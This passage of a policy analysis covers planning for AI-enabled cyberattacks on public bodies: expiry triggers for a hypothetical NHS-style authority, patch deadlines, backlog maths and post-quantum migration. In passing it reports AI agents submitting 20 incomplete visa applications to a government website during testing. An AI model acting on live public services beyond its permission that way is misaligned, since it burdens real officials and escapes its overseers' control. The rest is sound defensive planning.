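Every action on the map has a tipping point, the condition under which it no longer meets the plan's objective. Its "sell-by date" is the estimated time when that condition will arrive, which varies by scenario. Planners choose possible successors in advance and prepare enough to keep them available. The map looks like a metro map, with stations where planners can switch to another action. In one illustration, the current policy fails after four years. One of its four possible successors lasts only about five more years, two work for the full century, and the fourth works in every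 scenario except one.

The dates only have to be roughly right. Haasnoot and colleagues consider it enough to know that a tipping point will arrive in about 50 years, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest.

By 2013, planners had developed adaptive plans for the Thames Estuary and were working on others for New York, New Zealand and the Rhine Delta. The Dutch government's Delta Programme adopted the pathways method and helped develop it further. The 2013 paper tested the method only on paper and with models, using a real Dutch water problem, and concluded that it deserved further testing. Most of these plans run for decades, so nobody will know for a long time how well they worked.

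Governments have reasons to be careful about borrowing from water managers. Hacking capability can jump by several months' worth of progress in an afternoon when a developer releases a new model, while the sea rises gradually. Attackers can also exploit the plan itself. If they know that a hospital disconnects its systems after a certain kind of alert, they can try to cause that alert. But expiry conditions transfer well, because they make planners decide what failure would look like while they still have time to prepare an alternative.

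### Five assumptions for a health authority

A hypothetical regional health authority in the north of England has four hospitals and 30 clinics. Its six security specialists work office hours, and one duty IT manager covers the night. Its laboratory system is 14 years old and no longer gets patches. On 1 June 2026 it adopts the following table.

| Assumption | Owner | Source to watch | Trigger | Action agreed beforehand | Longest response time |
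|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No open-weight model can take over a small, weakly defended network on its own | Head of security | UK AISI's published tests | A government tester reports that an open-weight model has completed The Last Ones | Take the clinics' unsupported servers off the internet | 72 hours |
| 2. An intruder needs at least a day to get from a first foothold to patient records | Head of IT operations | Public reports of incidents | An official or a company says that a model has broken into a defended network within hours | Pay a firm to watch the network at night for two weeks | 24 hours |
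| 3. Nobody is exploiting a flaw in the product that staff use to log in from home | Duty IT manager | Alerts from the maker and the NCSC | Either one confirms such an attack | Switch off remote access and call essential staff in | 1 hour |
| 4. We can restore patient records from backups within two days | Head of infrastructure | Monthly restore test | A test fails or takes more than 48 hours | Stop other projects, fix the cause and repeat the test | 14 days |
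| 5. An intruder can't get from the office network to the old laboratory system | Laboratory director | Quarterly test by outside specialists | The specialists get across | Disconnect the system and send results out through a one-way link | 48 hours |

The response times include nights and weekends and cover the whole action, not just the first meeting about it. Every owner needs a deputy who can act without asking permission.

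Some of the actions depend on earlier work. The laboratory director can't start using a one-way link within 48 hours unless one has already been bought and installed. Installation takes six weeks, so the authority has to do it now, as a hedging action. The fourth row may be the most valuable, even though it doesn't mention AI, because a working backup is useful no matter who the attacker is.

Other actions disrupt medical care. When the duty manager switches off remote access, a consultant at home cannot view a scan at 3 a.m. The authority should work out how she will see the scan before it approves the row.

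### Replaying three events from 2026

A table like this becomes less convincing when somebody tries it on real events. By late June, Senator Warner had relayed a claim that Mythos had broken into almost all of the NSA's classified systems within hours. That claim sets off the second trigger, so the authority spends £21,000 on two weeks of monitoring, at an assumed £1,500 a night.

For the authority, this is a false alarm. No public evidence confirmed the break-in, and the NSA's test gave criminals no more access to Mythos than they already had. The trigger is too loose because it accepts any official's claim. It should require an attack on a real victim, confirmed by the victim, the investigators or the company whose model the attackers used. The owner should spend no more than an hour on phone calls about an unconfirmed claim. The tighter trigger would still have fired in September, when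 Anthropic reported a takeover of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

On Thursday 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 had completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. This activates the first trigger, as intended, and the 72 hours run out on Sunday, one day before the date by which Moonshot planned to publish the weights. If the authority had written "three working days" instead, the deadline would have been Tuesday 28 July, and attackers could have had the model before then. A sensitive trigger makes sense here, even though one success in ten is weak evidence of the model's reliability, because the action takes little effort and the authority should take those servers off the internet anyway.

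The table does not cover ARTEX, the public attack tool that various malicious actors had been using since at least August. No trigger fires, because ARTEX is not a new model, set no record on a cyber range and had no known connection with the authority's remote-access product. The table has triggers for better models but none for the spread of ordinary tools.

| Event | Result | Correction |
|---|---|---|
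| Claim about Mythos and the NSA, late June | Trigger 2 fires falsely | Require a real attack and confirmation |
| Test of Kimi K3, 23 July | Trigger 1 fires in time | Keep the weekend in the deadline |
| Use of ARTEX, from August | Missed | Add a trigger for any public AI tool that attackers use against public bodies |

The new trigger would have fired by 13 November, when the FBI was warning about ARTEX. That is still about three months after the first known use, because a trigger can't fire until somebody sees and reports the event. The authority might have done better by checking its own logs for unusual scanning.

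It would probably have been safer by August anyway. The AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC saw that autumn exploited old weaknesses, and the action in July had already removed some of them. Planners will always miss some events, so they should prefer actions that also help against threats they didn't think of.

Replays are too easy if the person who wrote the triggers also picks the events. A colleague should pick the events and include a few alarming headlines that turned out not to matter.

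### Why an 18-month project has to start early

Lead time is the delay between deciding on a change and having it work. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, write that defence planning has relied on the timescales of weapons programmes and science staying aligned. They expect AI to make them diverge. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine formally began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031, and the class is meant to serve until late in the century.

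Replacing the laboratory system takes only 18 months, but the problem is the same. The new system has to withstand the attackers of the month when it goes live. If models' time horizon doubles every four months, by then it will be

2^(18/4) = 22.6,

or about 23 times as long as it is today. A specification based on today's attackers would be badly out of date before the first patient's blood test went through the system.

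The number is much less certain than it looks. A doubling time of four and a half months gives 16, while three and a half months gives 35. The table uses the range of published estimates. Its last column starts from 14 hours, UK AISI's rough figure for the strongest models in summer 2026 with a high token limit, and counts 40 hours as a working week.

| Doubling time | Growth in 18 months | Growth if the project is six months late | What 14 hours becomes in 18 months |
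|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 4.8 times | 8 times | Under two working weeks |
| 4.7 months | 14 times | 34 times | Five weeks |
| 4 months | 22.6 times | 64 times | Eight weeks |
| 2.5 months | 147 times | 776 times | About a year |

No existing test could confirm the lower rows, because a forecast horizon of eight weeks is far longer than any that testers have measured. Progress could also slow down, or horizons could become a poor guide to real attacks. The table is a poor forecast, but it shows that an estimate based on one growth rate can't support an 18-month decision.

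Lead time also limits what triggers can do. Suppose the separate network around the laboratory system would fail against models with a particular time horizon. The one-way link takes a month and a half to install. If horizons double every four months, they grow by about 30% during the installation, so the trigger has to fire when models reach about 77% of the dangerous level. The replacement system takes 18 months, so its trigger would have to fire at about 4%. Hardly anyone would be worried at that point, and a manager who asked for several million pounds would probably not get it. The authority should therefore order the new system now and use triggers for the stopgaps.

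Pathways are useful here. The old system stays behind its separate network until outside specialists get across. The one-way link then takes over until test results arrive too slowly for doctors to use safely. The laboratory might define that as more than one in 20 urgent results arriving over an hour late. After that, the hospital sends urgent samples to a neighbouring laboratory under a contract it has already signed. None of these conditions depends on a forecast of AI progress. The authority only has to have each measure ready before the previous one fails.

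### Choosing across several growth rates

The authority still has to decide which replacement to buy. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes an approach called robust decision making. Analysts run a model hundreds or thousands of times to see how each plan performs across many plausible futures, instead of choosing the best plan for one forecast. According to *Adapt or Perish*, a review of planning methods, analysts test a candidate plan against these futures, find the combinations of conditions that make it fail, and add hedging actions. They then repeat the process with other candidates and choose the most robust plan.

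A health authority can do a crude version with a spreadsheet. The costs below, in millions of pounds, are invented. Each is the purchase price plus expected losses from attacks over five years.

| Option | Slow growth (8 months) | Middle (4 months) | Fast (2.5 months) | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar system with current support | 4 | 6 | 15 | 7 |
| System that can also run disconnected | 6 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
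| Fully separate system with its own night staff | 9 | 9 | 9 | 5 |

An option's regret is how much more it costs than the cheapest option in the same future. A planner who believed only the four-month estimate would buy the similar system and save £1 million. But if growth were fast, that system would cost £7 million more than the second option. The second option's regret is never more than £2 million, so it is the safer choice across the range of futures.

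The cautious choice isn't always right. If slow and middle growth are equally likely, the similar system is cheaper on average as long as the chance of fast growth is below about 18%. A finance director who is sure the chance is that low has a reasonable case for buying the similar system. People who disagree can then debate that probability, which is more useful than debating whether someone "takes AI seriously".

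### Who may take a service offline at night

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy was short enough to finish overnight, so a plan that has to wait until morning for the chief executive's decision could fail even if every trigger works. The authority has to decide in advance who can disconnect which systems.

Disconnecting a service is worthwhile if the chance of a serious intrusion is greater than the cost of the outage divided by the cost of the intrusion. Suppose a night without the booking website costs £5,000 and an intrusion through it would cost £2 million. Any chance above 0.25% then justifies disconnecting it, so the duty manager should act on a fairly vague warning. If losing patient records for a night does harm equivalent to £400,000, and an intrusion would do £8 million, the chance has to be above 5%. Both calculations assume that disconnecting stops the attack completely,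 which it may not. Harm to patients is hard to measure in pounds, but the comparison shows why the same threshold shouldn't apply to every system.

| Service | Who can disconnect it at night | Who has to hear at once | Who can reconnect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website and bookings | Duty IT manager | Head of security | Head of security |
| Remote access | Duty IT manager | Night managers at all four hospitals | Head of security |
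| Patient records | Duty IT manager together with the on-call medical director, or either one alone if the other doesn't answer within 15 minutes | Every ward | Both, after a check |
| Intensive-care equipment | The senior doctor on the unit | Duty IT manager | The same doctor, with an engineer |

Staff also need a promise that nobody will punish them for a reasonable false alarm. Without one, the duty manager will tend to wait, because she would take all the blame for an unnecessary outage but share the blame for an attack with the rest of the organisation.

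Purchasing can cause the same delay. The second row of the authority's plan allows 24 hours to hire a monitoring firm, which is impossible if a purchase takes six weeks. The authority should sign the contract in advance, fix the nightly price, and let the on-call director spend up to, say, £75,000 without further approval. The contract must also guarantee capacity, because an event that worries one hospital will probably worry them all, and they may all call the same firm.

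IAPS proposed that the US government keep a reserve of experts who already have security clearances, sign contracts that let it bring in extra help quickly, and create a council that would meet once an AI incident passed a defined level of severity. The clearances are the best part because they are slow to arrange during an emergency. Several health authorities could do the same on a smaller scale by vetting each other's technicians and giving them dormant accounts that the system's owner can switch on.

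### What the Super Intelligence Force can do for a local planner

The US Super Intelligence Force's mandate is mostly to study and coordinate, so local planners may not be able to rely on it to notice a danger before they do and issue instructions.

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the 120 days began when the Force adopted its charter on 15 October. The deadline would then be 12 February 2027, or 1 February if the count started with the announcement. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Force. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the Force's findings will go to the President and his chief of staff and are to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible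 harm from too much regulation. The sectors the paper lists include finance, energy, transport and emergency services, but it doesn't mention hospitals by name.

Clayton has described the government's role more forcefully. He said that Americans want it to be the "cop on the beat" and to require AI developers to address any harm they cause, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). But members discussed no new laws or rules at the Force's first meeting, Stan reports, citing Bloomberg. They agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers. Representative Josh Gottheimer questioned whether the Force would produce concrete protections or serve as a public-relations exercise, and Representative Lori Trahan said it lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress. Their criticism is fair, at least on the Force's October mandate,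 because the Force has no announced power to order a hospital to disconnect anything or to send anyone to help.

Its most useful product for planners could be a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the group's vice-chairs, is to build it. According to Hindustan Times, the charter also proposes considering whether to require such reports by law.

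A recent incident shows the need for it. MeriTalk, citing The New York Times, reported that Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August. The applications did little obvious harm, but agents that can fill in a visa form could also send a hospital false referrals, and staff might spend days sorting them from real ones. The health authority's table would not have flagged the visa applications, because no outside source was reporting them at the time.

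Even a good reporting system would inform only the government. Hospitals would benefit if someone passed the warnings on, with permission to act on them, and the Force hasn't said how that would work. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Trump said the Force would reach out to critical-infrastructure providers, among others. American hospital groups could use that outreach to ask for warnings with a deadline. A British authority would have to hope the NCSC received them too.

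The Justice Department has set up a separate task force. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it will organise the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI and act as the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. That could matter to a hospital after an attack, when investigators want the hospital's logs, but it won't help during the attack itself. For now, a local plan should treat both bodies as possible sources of information and shouldn't rely on either to act.

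### Rehearsing the plan

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts which AI security work to prioritize. Incident-response playbooks ranked third for cost-effectiveness, although they weren't among the ten most important areas. The testing company Irregular helped design the study and could profit from some of the other recommendations. The playbook ranking is still plausible, because playbooks cost little compared with new hardware.

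Until staff have practised a playbook, they can't be sure its steps will work. Suppose an overnight response needs four things to go right: someone reads the alert, the duty manager answers, the manager reaches the medical director, and a technician knows how to disconnect the system. If each works 90% of the time, the whole response works 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Deputies help a great deal. If a manager and two deputies each answer within 15 minutes 80% of the time, the chance that at least one of them does is 99%, provided they don't all miss the call for the same reason.

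Exercises show which steps in a plan are weak. The authority could run a short discussion every quarter, in which an outsider describes a new event and the people responsible for responding say what they would do. Twice a year, it should hold an unannounced exercise at night and time it from the trigger to the finished action. Staff should actually disconnect something that can be disconnected without harm, because people often discover only then that the password has changed or that the switch is in a locked room. Once a year, a hospital should spend a few hours working on paper, with extra staff on hand to protect patients.

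If the exercise takes four hours but the limit in the table is one hour, someone has to either speed up the process or raise the limit. Raising the limit is acceptable only if the plan still works with a four-hour delay.

### Too many alarms and too many revisions

New triggers are easy to add after each surprise, but each one adds false alarms. If ten triggers each have a 5% chance of firing falsely in a month, the authority can expect six false alarms a year, compared with three from the original five triggers. After enough false alarms, a trigger's owner will start to assume that the next alarm is false too. A trigger that leads to a simple check can be sensitive, but one that closes a service should need stronger evidence. The authority should record every firing and drop any trigger that has never changed a decision.

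A trigger tied to one vendor's benchmark has other problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so an authority that watched only that benchmark would have thought the danger had reached its maximum, and its trigger could not have shown whether the next model was more capable. The developer may also choose when to publish a result, or stop publishing it. A trigger should accept evidence from at least two kinds of source, such as a government cyber range and confirmed incidents.

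The other extreme is to wait for a successful attack on another hospital. Such an attack is relevant evidence and hard to fake, but it comes late, and these attacks may be too rare to show a trend. Near misses are better evidence. If intruders reach the edge of the laboratory network twice in a month and fail both times, the laboratory director learns about the threat without losing any patient data.

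Constant revision also causes harm, but more slowly. If 400 employees each spend 15 minutes reading a new version of the plan, every revision takes 100 working hours. Weekly revisions would take 5,200 hours a year, roughly three full-time jobs, and staff might still follow last month's version during an incident. Quarterly revisions would take 400 hours a year.

The authority can avoid most of this by keeping the threat evidence separate from the instructions. The head of security can update the evidence every day. The night staff's one-page instructions should change only when a trigger fires, an exercise fails or the quarterly review finds a real problem. Only the people whose job has changed should have to read the new version. Each row of the table should also show when its owner last checked it, so that a row that is still correct after six months without changes doesn't look neglected.

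## Finding and repairing weaknesses faster

A plan can give the duty manager an hour to disconnect a server, but somebody has to repair it before it goes back online. Peter Haigh describes this repair work in NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published alongside the Astra results. Of the things he asks for, speed will be the hardest for a small public body to achieve.

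### The order of work

The table lists Haigh's advice, as Infosecurity Magazine summarises it, in a workable order. The last column is an interpretation of the advice for a council with one technician or a hospital with a small IT team.

| Step | What the NCSC asks | What it demands of a small body |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce exposure | Remove internet access from systems that don't need it, put others behind a company login or private connection, and take offline any old system that staff can't scan, patch or monitor | A few days' work, plus an argument with the department that still uses the old system |
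| Know what is connected | Keep track of every system and its owner | A scan to find the machines, and a person to establish who may switch each one off |
| Patch | Find and deal with flaws "within hours, not days" | Automatic updates, and somebody on call at night |
| Detect | Watch continuously for signs of an intruder | A shared monitoring service, since few small bodies can staff their own |
| Isolate and recover | Cut off compromised systems while critical services continue | Separate networks, paper procedures and backups that staff have tested |
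| Protect accounts | Use passkeys and guard administrators' accounts | Mostly staff time |

A council can start disconnecting exposed systems before it finishes the complete inventory that would logically come first. The inventory can take months, but a scan from outside finds many of the exposed systems in a day. Once the council removes a product from the internet, it also no longer has to apply emergency patches to that product.

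According to Computer Weekly, the NCSC's earlier advice for systems that have to stay online was to start at the edge of the network and work inwards, through cloud services to machines on the premises. Organisations should replace old systems that they can't bring back into support.

"Within hours" is the most demanding item. A single technician who works 37 hours a week is there for 22% of it, so a warning that arrives at a random time has a 78% chance of coming when nobody is at work. A warning that arrives at 5 p.m. on Friday could wait 64 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday. Covering every hour of the week takes about 4.5 people (168/37), before allowing for holidays and sickness.

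The advice is easier to follow if "dealing with" a flaw doesn't always mean patching it. The council's on-call technician could take the payments site offline at midnight and install the patch in the morning. A hospital has less freedom, because the manufacturer often has to approve any change to a scanner's software. Staff may have to disconnect the scanner from the network and carry images to the ward on a disk.

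Organisations do not have to treat every flaw this way. According to the NCSC figures in Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*, more than 40,000 vulnerabilities were newly catalogued in 2025, and CISA added about 400 of them to its list of exploited flaws. That is roughly 110 new flaws a day, of which attackers were known to be using about one. Attackers first used around 40 of the 400 as zero-days, before a patch was available. Fast patching could not have protected the first victims, so limiting exposure, detecting attacks and isolating systems matter even for an organisation that patches perfectly.

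Recovery can take longer than any of this. Some of the Department for Work and Pensions' online services stayed down for days after the attack in late November. On the fifth day, millions of people still couldn't use many of the benefit systems, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Councils have far fewer technical staff than the department, so a council that runs a hardship fund should know how it would pay people for a week without its website.

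### How far repair lags behind attack

Officials will often hear that attackers now exploit a flaw less than a day after disclosure, on average, but that figure is hard to trace to a measurement. CSA Singapore's warning in April described what attackers with AI tools can do and gave no average. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the American patching directive, says only that attackers' use of AI "may further narrow" the time defenders have.

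An average of this kind is also easy to misread. It leaves out flaws that nobody exploited, and it may count a zero-day as a negative number of days. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws five days after disclosure and a tenth flaw 60 days before. The average is

(9 × 5 − 60)/10 = −1.5 days,

yet defenders had five days to fix nine of the ten.

Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study of security incidents, covers more than 13,000 organisations. According to CyberScoop, it found that the median time to fully patch a flaw in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue rose from 32 days to 43. Organisations should fix these flaws first because attackers have already used them.

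Much of the underlying data came from the security company Qualys. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) says that Qualys analysed more than a billion anonymised repair records covering four editions of the Verizon report. Qualys sells tools for managing vulnerabilities, so it benefits from concern about backlogs. But organisations without such tools may well be slower to make repairs than Qualys's customers.

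The 43-day figure understates the problem. It is a median, although the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* calls it a mean, and a few very slow repairs could push the mean well above it. Organisations also fully fixed only 26% of the catalogue's flaws in 2025, down from 38%. Since about three-quarters were not fully fixed, 43 days is presumably the median for finished repairs rather than for all the flaws.

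The benefit of repairing a flaw faster depends on when attackers try to exploit it. If an exposed flaw has a 1% chance of being exploited each day, the chance of a break-in is 35% with a 43-day repair (1 − 0.99⁴³) and 3% with a three-day repair. If attackers try every reachable server on the first evening, a three-day repair prevents no more break-ins than a 43-day one.

Some attacks don't need an unpatched flaw. The three-hour cloud takeover began with a stolen access token, so faster patching would not have prevented it, although better control of accounts might have.

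### CISA's three-day deadline

On 10 June 2026 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which civilian federal agencies must follow. Its shortest deadline for patching is three days. Federal patching deadlines had previously averaged two to three weeks, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on 'highest risk' vulnerabilities* (2026).

The deadline depends on four questions. Can outsiders reach the system over a public network? Is the flaw in the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities? Can attackers reliably automate the attack, from finding a target to exploiting it? Would they gain total or only partial control? CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all 16 combinations of answers, and the table below condenses them.

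| Exposed? | Automatable? | In catalogue, total control | In catalogue, partial control | Not in catalogue, total control | Not in catalogue, partial control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3 days + check | 3 days | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | 3 days + check | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | 3 days + check | 14 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| No | No | 14 days | 14 days | Next upgrade | Next upgrade |

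The "check" is a search for signs that an intruder got in before the patch, since patching doesn't remove someone already inside.

Agencies have three days to fix an exposed flaw that attackers could exploit automatically to take total control, even if no attack is known and the flaw isn't in the catalogue. This is sensible when a model can write an exploit before anyone has reported one.

The automation column will probably go out of date fastest. A flaw that takes a skilled person to exploit today may need only a model next spring. For an exposed, uncatalogued flaw that gives an attacker total control, changing the entry from "no" to "yes" cuts the deadline from 14 days to three. FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, avoids this problem by telling providers to assume attackers can automate an exploit unless the providers have evidence otherwise, as it explains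 in its response to the directive (FedRAMP, 2026). This approach seems safer, though it will give providers more urgent work.

The directive exempts national security systems and certain systems of the Department of War and the intelligence community. It doesn't directly bind contractors, but agencies have to review their contracts with companies that run or support federal systems, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. State and local bodies don't have to follow the directive, though AFCEA, an association for defence and security professionals, reports that CISA "strongly encouraged" them to adopt it.

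CISA's order also gives less attention to the inside of a network than to its edge. According to Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to "patch smarter"* (2026), this is because intruders usually move through a network's core using valid login details and badly configured systems. Separating networks and strengthening logins work better against that than patches do.

Agencies that would have severe difficulty installing a particular patch can contact CISA about it. Cloud providers don't have to complete a repair by the same deadline if they first reduce the flaw's danger so that attackers can no longer automate the attack or reach the system from the internet. Agencies most need instructions for flaws that have no patch and flaws that attackers are already using before CISA has catalogued them, but Wiley Rein points out that the guidance doesn't cover either kind.

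There are no compliance figures yet because agencies don't have to meet the new deadlines until 7 December 2026. Cloud providers have a grace period until 7 March 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any that haven't adopted its matching rules.

The best evidence so far that agencies can meet the deadlines is CISA's analysis of one unnamed agency. About 1% of that agency's vulnerabilities needed a repair within three days, and more than 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said CISA had avoided a 24-hour deadline because it thought agencies could meet a three-day one. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, doubted that more than a hundred agencies could. Wiley Rein called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic".

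Both sides may be right about different agencies. An agency that knows which 1% of flaws to fix can feasibly fix them in three days, but one without a reliable inventory could spend that time looking for the affected machines.

### The queue of open flaws

Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, connects repair speed to backlog:

open flaws = arrivals per day × mean days to repair.

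If an organisation has ten new flaws a day and takes an average of 43 days to repair each one, it has 430 unrepaired flaws at any moment. Cutting the average repair time to three days would reduce that number to 30.

The law uses the mean repair time, but Verizon published the median. If repair times follow an exponential distribution, in which an open flaw has the same chance of repair every day, the mean is the median divided by ln 2. A median of 43 days then gives a mean of 62 days and 620 open flaws. Real repair times may be even more uneven, so the estimate of 430 open flaws is probably too low for an organisation with Verizon's median.

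The total also says little about danger. Take an agency with the mix that CISA found: 1% of flaws urgent, 60% deferred and 39% in between. Suppose it repairs them after an average of three, 180 and 30 days. With ten arrivals a day, it has

10 × (0.01 × 3 + 0.60 × 180 + 0.39 × 30) ≈ 1,200

flaws open, almost three times as many as an agency that fixes everything in an average of 43 days. But on average only 0.3 of them are urgent, compared with 4.3 at the other agency. A manager who judged the security team by its total backlog would push it towards easy repairs and away from the dangerous ones.

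Little's law gives a stable average only if repairs keep up with new weaknesses over time. When they don't, the queue grows every day by the difference. The NCSC expects this to happen to many organisations. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told them to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI tools uncover flaws that have sat in code for years, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*.

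Suppose arrivals jump from 10 a day to 30 for two months, then return to 10. The table shows what happens to a team that starts with no backlog.

| Repairs per day | Backlog after 60 days | Days to clear it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1,080 | 540 |
| 15 | 900 | 180 |
| 24 | 360 | 26 |

The first team kept up comfortably before the wave but needs almost 18 months to recover from it, because it can make only two more repairs a day than it normally needs to. Raising its capacity by a quarter cuts the recovery to six months. This is a good reason to automate routine updates before a wave arrives, even though the extra capacity looks unnecessary then.

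Sorting flaws by urgency helps even more, up to a point. If 1% of new flaws are urgent, even the slowest team can fix those on the day they arrive and let the rest wait. But if AI makes half of new flaws urgent, the team faces 15 urgent flaws a day and can fix only 12. Sorting can't make up that shortfall, so the team has to start disconnecting systems.

Verizon's data suggest that vulnerabilities were already appearing faster than organisations fixed them in 2025. Security Point Break (2026) reports that organisations proactively fixed 63.7 million instances of vulnerabilities, about 30% more than the year before, while the total number of instances rose 78%, from 296 million to 527 million. An instance is one flaw on one machine, so part of the increase may come from counting more machines. The data still fit Abbasi's account of defenders who work harder every year and fall further behind.

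### When the patch does the damage

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted hospitals and airlines. The update had installed automatically, which is how the NCSC wants organisations to handle most patches.

Whether to install a patch immediately or test it first depends on the expected cost of each option. The hypothetical health authority estimates that a night without patient records would cost £400,000 and a serious intrusion would cost £8 million. If an untested patch has a 2% chance of taking the records system down for a night, installing it now has an expected cost of £8,000. Testing it for two weeks avoids that cost but leaves the flaw open. Immediate patching is therefore better if the delay would raise the chance of a serious intrusion by more than 0.1 percentage points.

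An exposed server under active attack easily passes that test. A flaw may not pass if only someone already inside the network could use it, and the authority can then reasonably wait. The calculation changes if a bad patch could stop a ventilator, because money is a poor measure of that harm.

There are usually options between patching everything tonight and waiting two weeks. The authority could patch the least critical server first, watch it for a few hours and then patch the rest, with a tested way to undo the change. For systems it can't patch, Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes advice to "apply and verify compensating controls", such as blocking all connections except the two that doctors need. The router error in Zero Energy showed why such controls need to be verified.

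### What shared help has delivered

Small organisations can't find most flaws themselves, let alone fix them, so they depend on software makers, governments and AI companies. Section 2 of Executive Order 14409 provides for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, which could collect reports of vulnerabilities, merge duplicates and send them to whoever can make the repair. There seem to be no published figures for how many flaws it has handled or how many patches resulted, so its benefit is unproven. The order's most visible result for defenders so far is CISA's directive, which officials described as one of the order's first outputs.

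Merging duplicate reports could become valuable if several models keep finding the same flaws, because people who maintain software already receive more reports than they can handle. The Center for Internet Security says backlogs had forced two programmes to close: one for cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, and a bug-reward scheme run by the company HackerOne. If the clearinghouse forwards ten times as many reports to the same few volunteers, the reports will just wait with them instead. Inspectors should judge whether the clearinghouse works by the median time from a report to an available patch.

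Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to Mythos for defence. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* points out that defenders can use AI to check their own code for flaws and strengthen it before it goes into use. But a long list of discovered flaws would not show how many have a patch, or how many hospitals have installed those patches.

Glasswing has shown that defenders can easily lose a head start. ICAEW's *The AI cyber wars are hotting up* reports that BT became the first British company to announce it had joined just as the export controls of June 2026 took Mythos out of use. A defender who relies on one restricted model needs another way to find and repair weaknesses.

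ICAEW adds that OpenAI has expanded its programme, Daybreak, to help find and patch flaws in open-source software. This could help organisations outside the programme, such as local councils, because much commercial software contains open-source code. OpenAI has also given British banks and other organisations access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a specialist model, and has announced subsidised access to its strongest cyber capabilities for defenders. Access and subsidies don't show how many flaws are repaired, so a public count of completed repairs would be better evidence for either company's programme.

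The British government has published more about how it uses such models on its own systems. *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* (Witts, 2026) reports that Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said their use had uncovered vulnerabilities that would previously have taken "weeks or months" to find. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes a team that ran its public code through six AI agents, each challenging the previous one's work. One agent downgraded a finding after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place. A team member then checked every line and dealt with the false alarms by hand.

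AI had sped up the search, but people still had to check what it found. The NCSC also recommends human review, and warns organisations about leaking information to a model or giving it too much access to live systems. A council without a software team would get little from this method, because it mostly runs other people's code and can't fix it.

Local bodies have received mainly advice and warnings. The UK government's open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats*, recommends the NCSC's free guidance and Early Warning service, which can tell an organisation about a potential attack before it gets worse. CISA publishes, also for free, its answers to three of the directive's four questions for every catalogued vulnerability, so an American town only has to work out whether its own system is exposed. Both services are useful, but an organisation with only one technician may be unable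 to act on a warning that arrives overnight.

Neighbouring councils could fill that gap by sharing staff. If ten councils each paid for half a post, they would have five people, barely enough to keep one on duty at all hours. They would also have to agree in advance that whoever is on duty may disconnect any council's systems.

### New cryptography, a repair that takes years

Replacing vulnerable encryption is much slower. The US government is moving to post-quantum cryptography under Executive Order 14412, and the December statement on AI discoveries made the work more urgent. Under the NCSC's 2025 timetable, British organisations have until 2028 to find out where they use vulnerable methods and make a plan, until 2031 to make the most important changes, and until 2035 to finish.

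Organizations can't switch to a new cryptographic method with one update, because both ends of a connection have to support it. If a hospital switches off the old method too early, it can lose contact with laboratories that haven't changed yet. Some devices have their cryptography built into the hardware, so the hospital has to wait for the manufacturer to design a replacement.

An organisation that has 1,200 affected systems and replaces 20 a month needs five years to replace them all. A second team would cut that to two and a half. If the inventory missed another 120 systems, those would still be vulnerable when the organisation announced that it had finished, so it is worth searching carefully even when the agencies urge speed.

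Mosca's inequality, a rule of thumb from the quantum-computing researcher Michele Mosca, shows who should start first. An organisation has a problem if

*x* + *y* > *z*,

where *x* is how long its data must stay secret, *y* is how long the change will take and *z* is the time until someone can break the old method. Attackers can record encrypted traffic today and read it later. If patient records have to stay secret for 30 years, the change takes five and an attack is ten years away, then 35 is greater than 10 and the hospital is already late.

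The hospital can still limit the damage by changing the links that carry patient records in the first year and leaving the canteen's ordering system until last. Attackers can then record one year of sensitive traffic instead of five.

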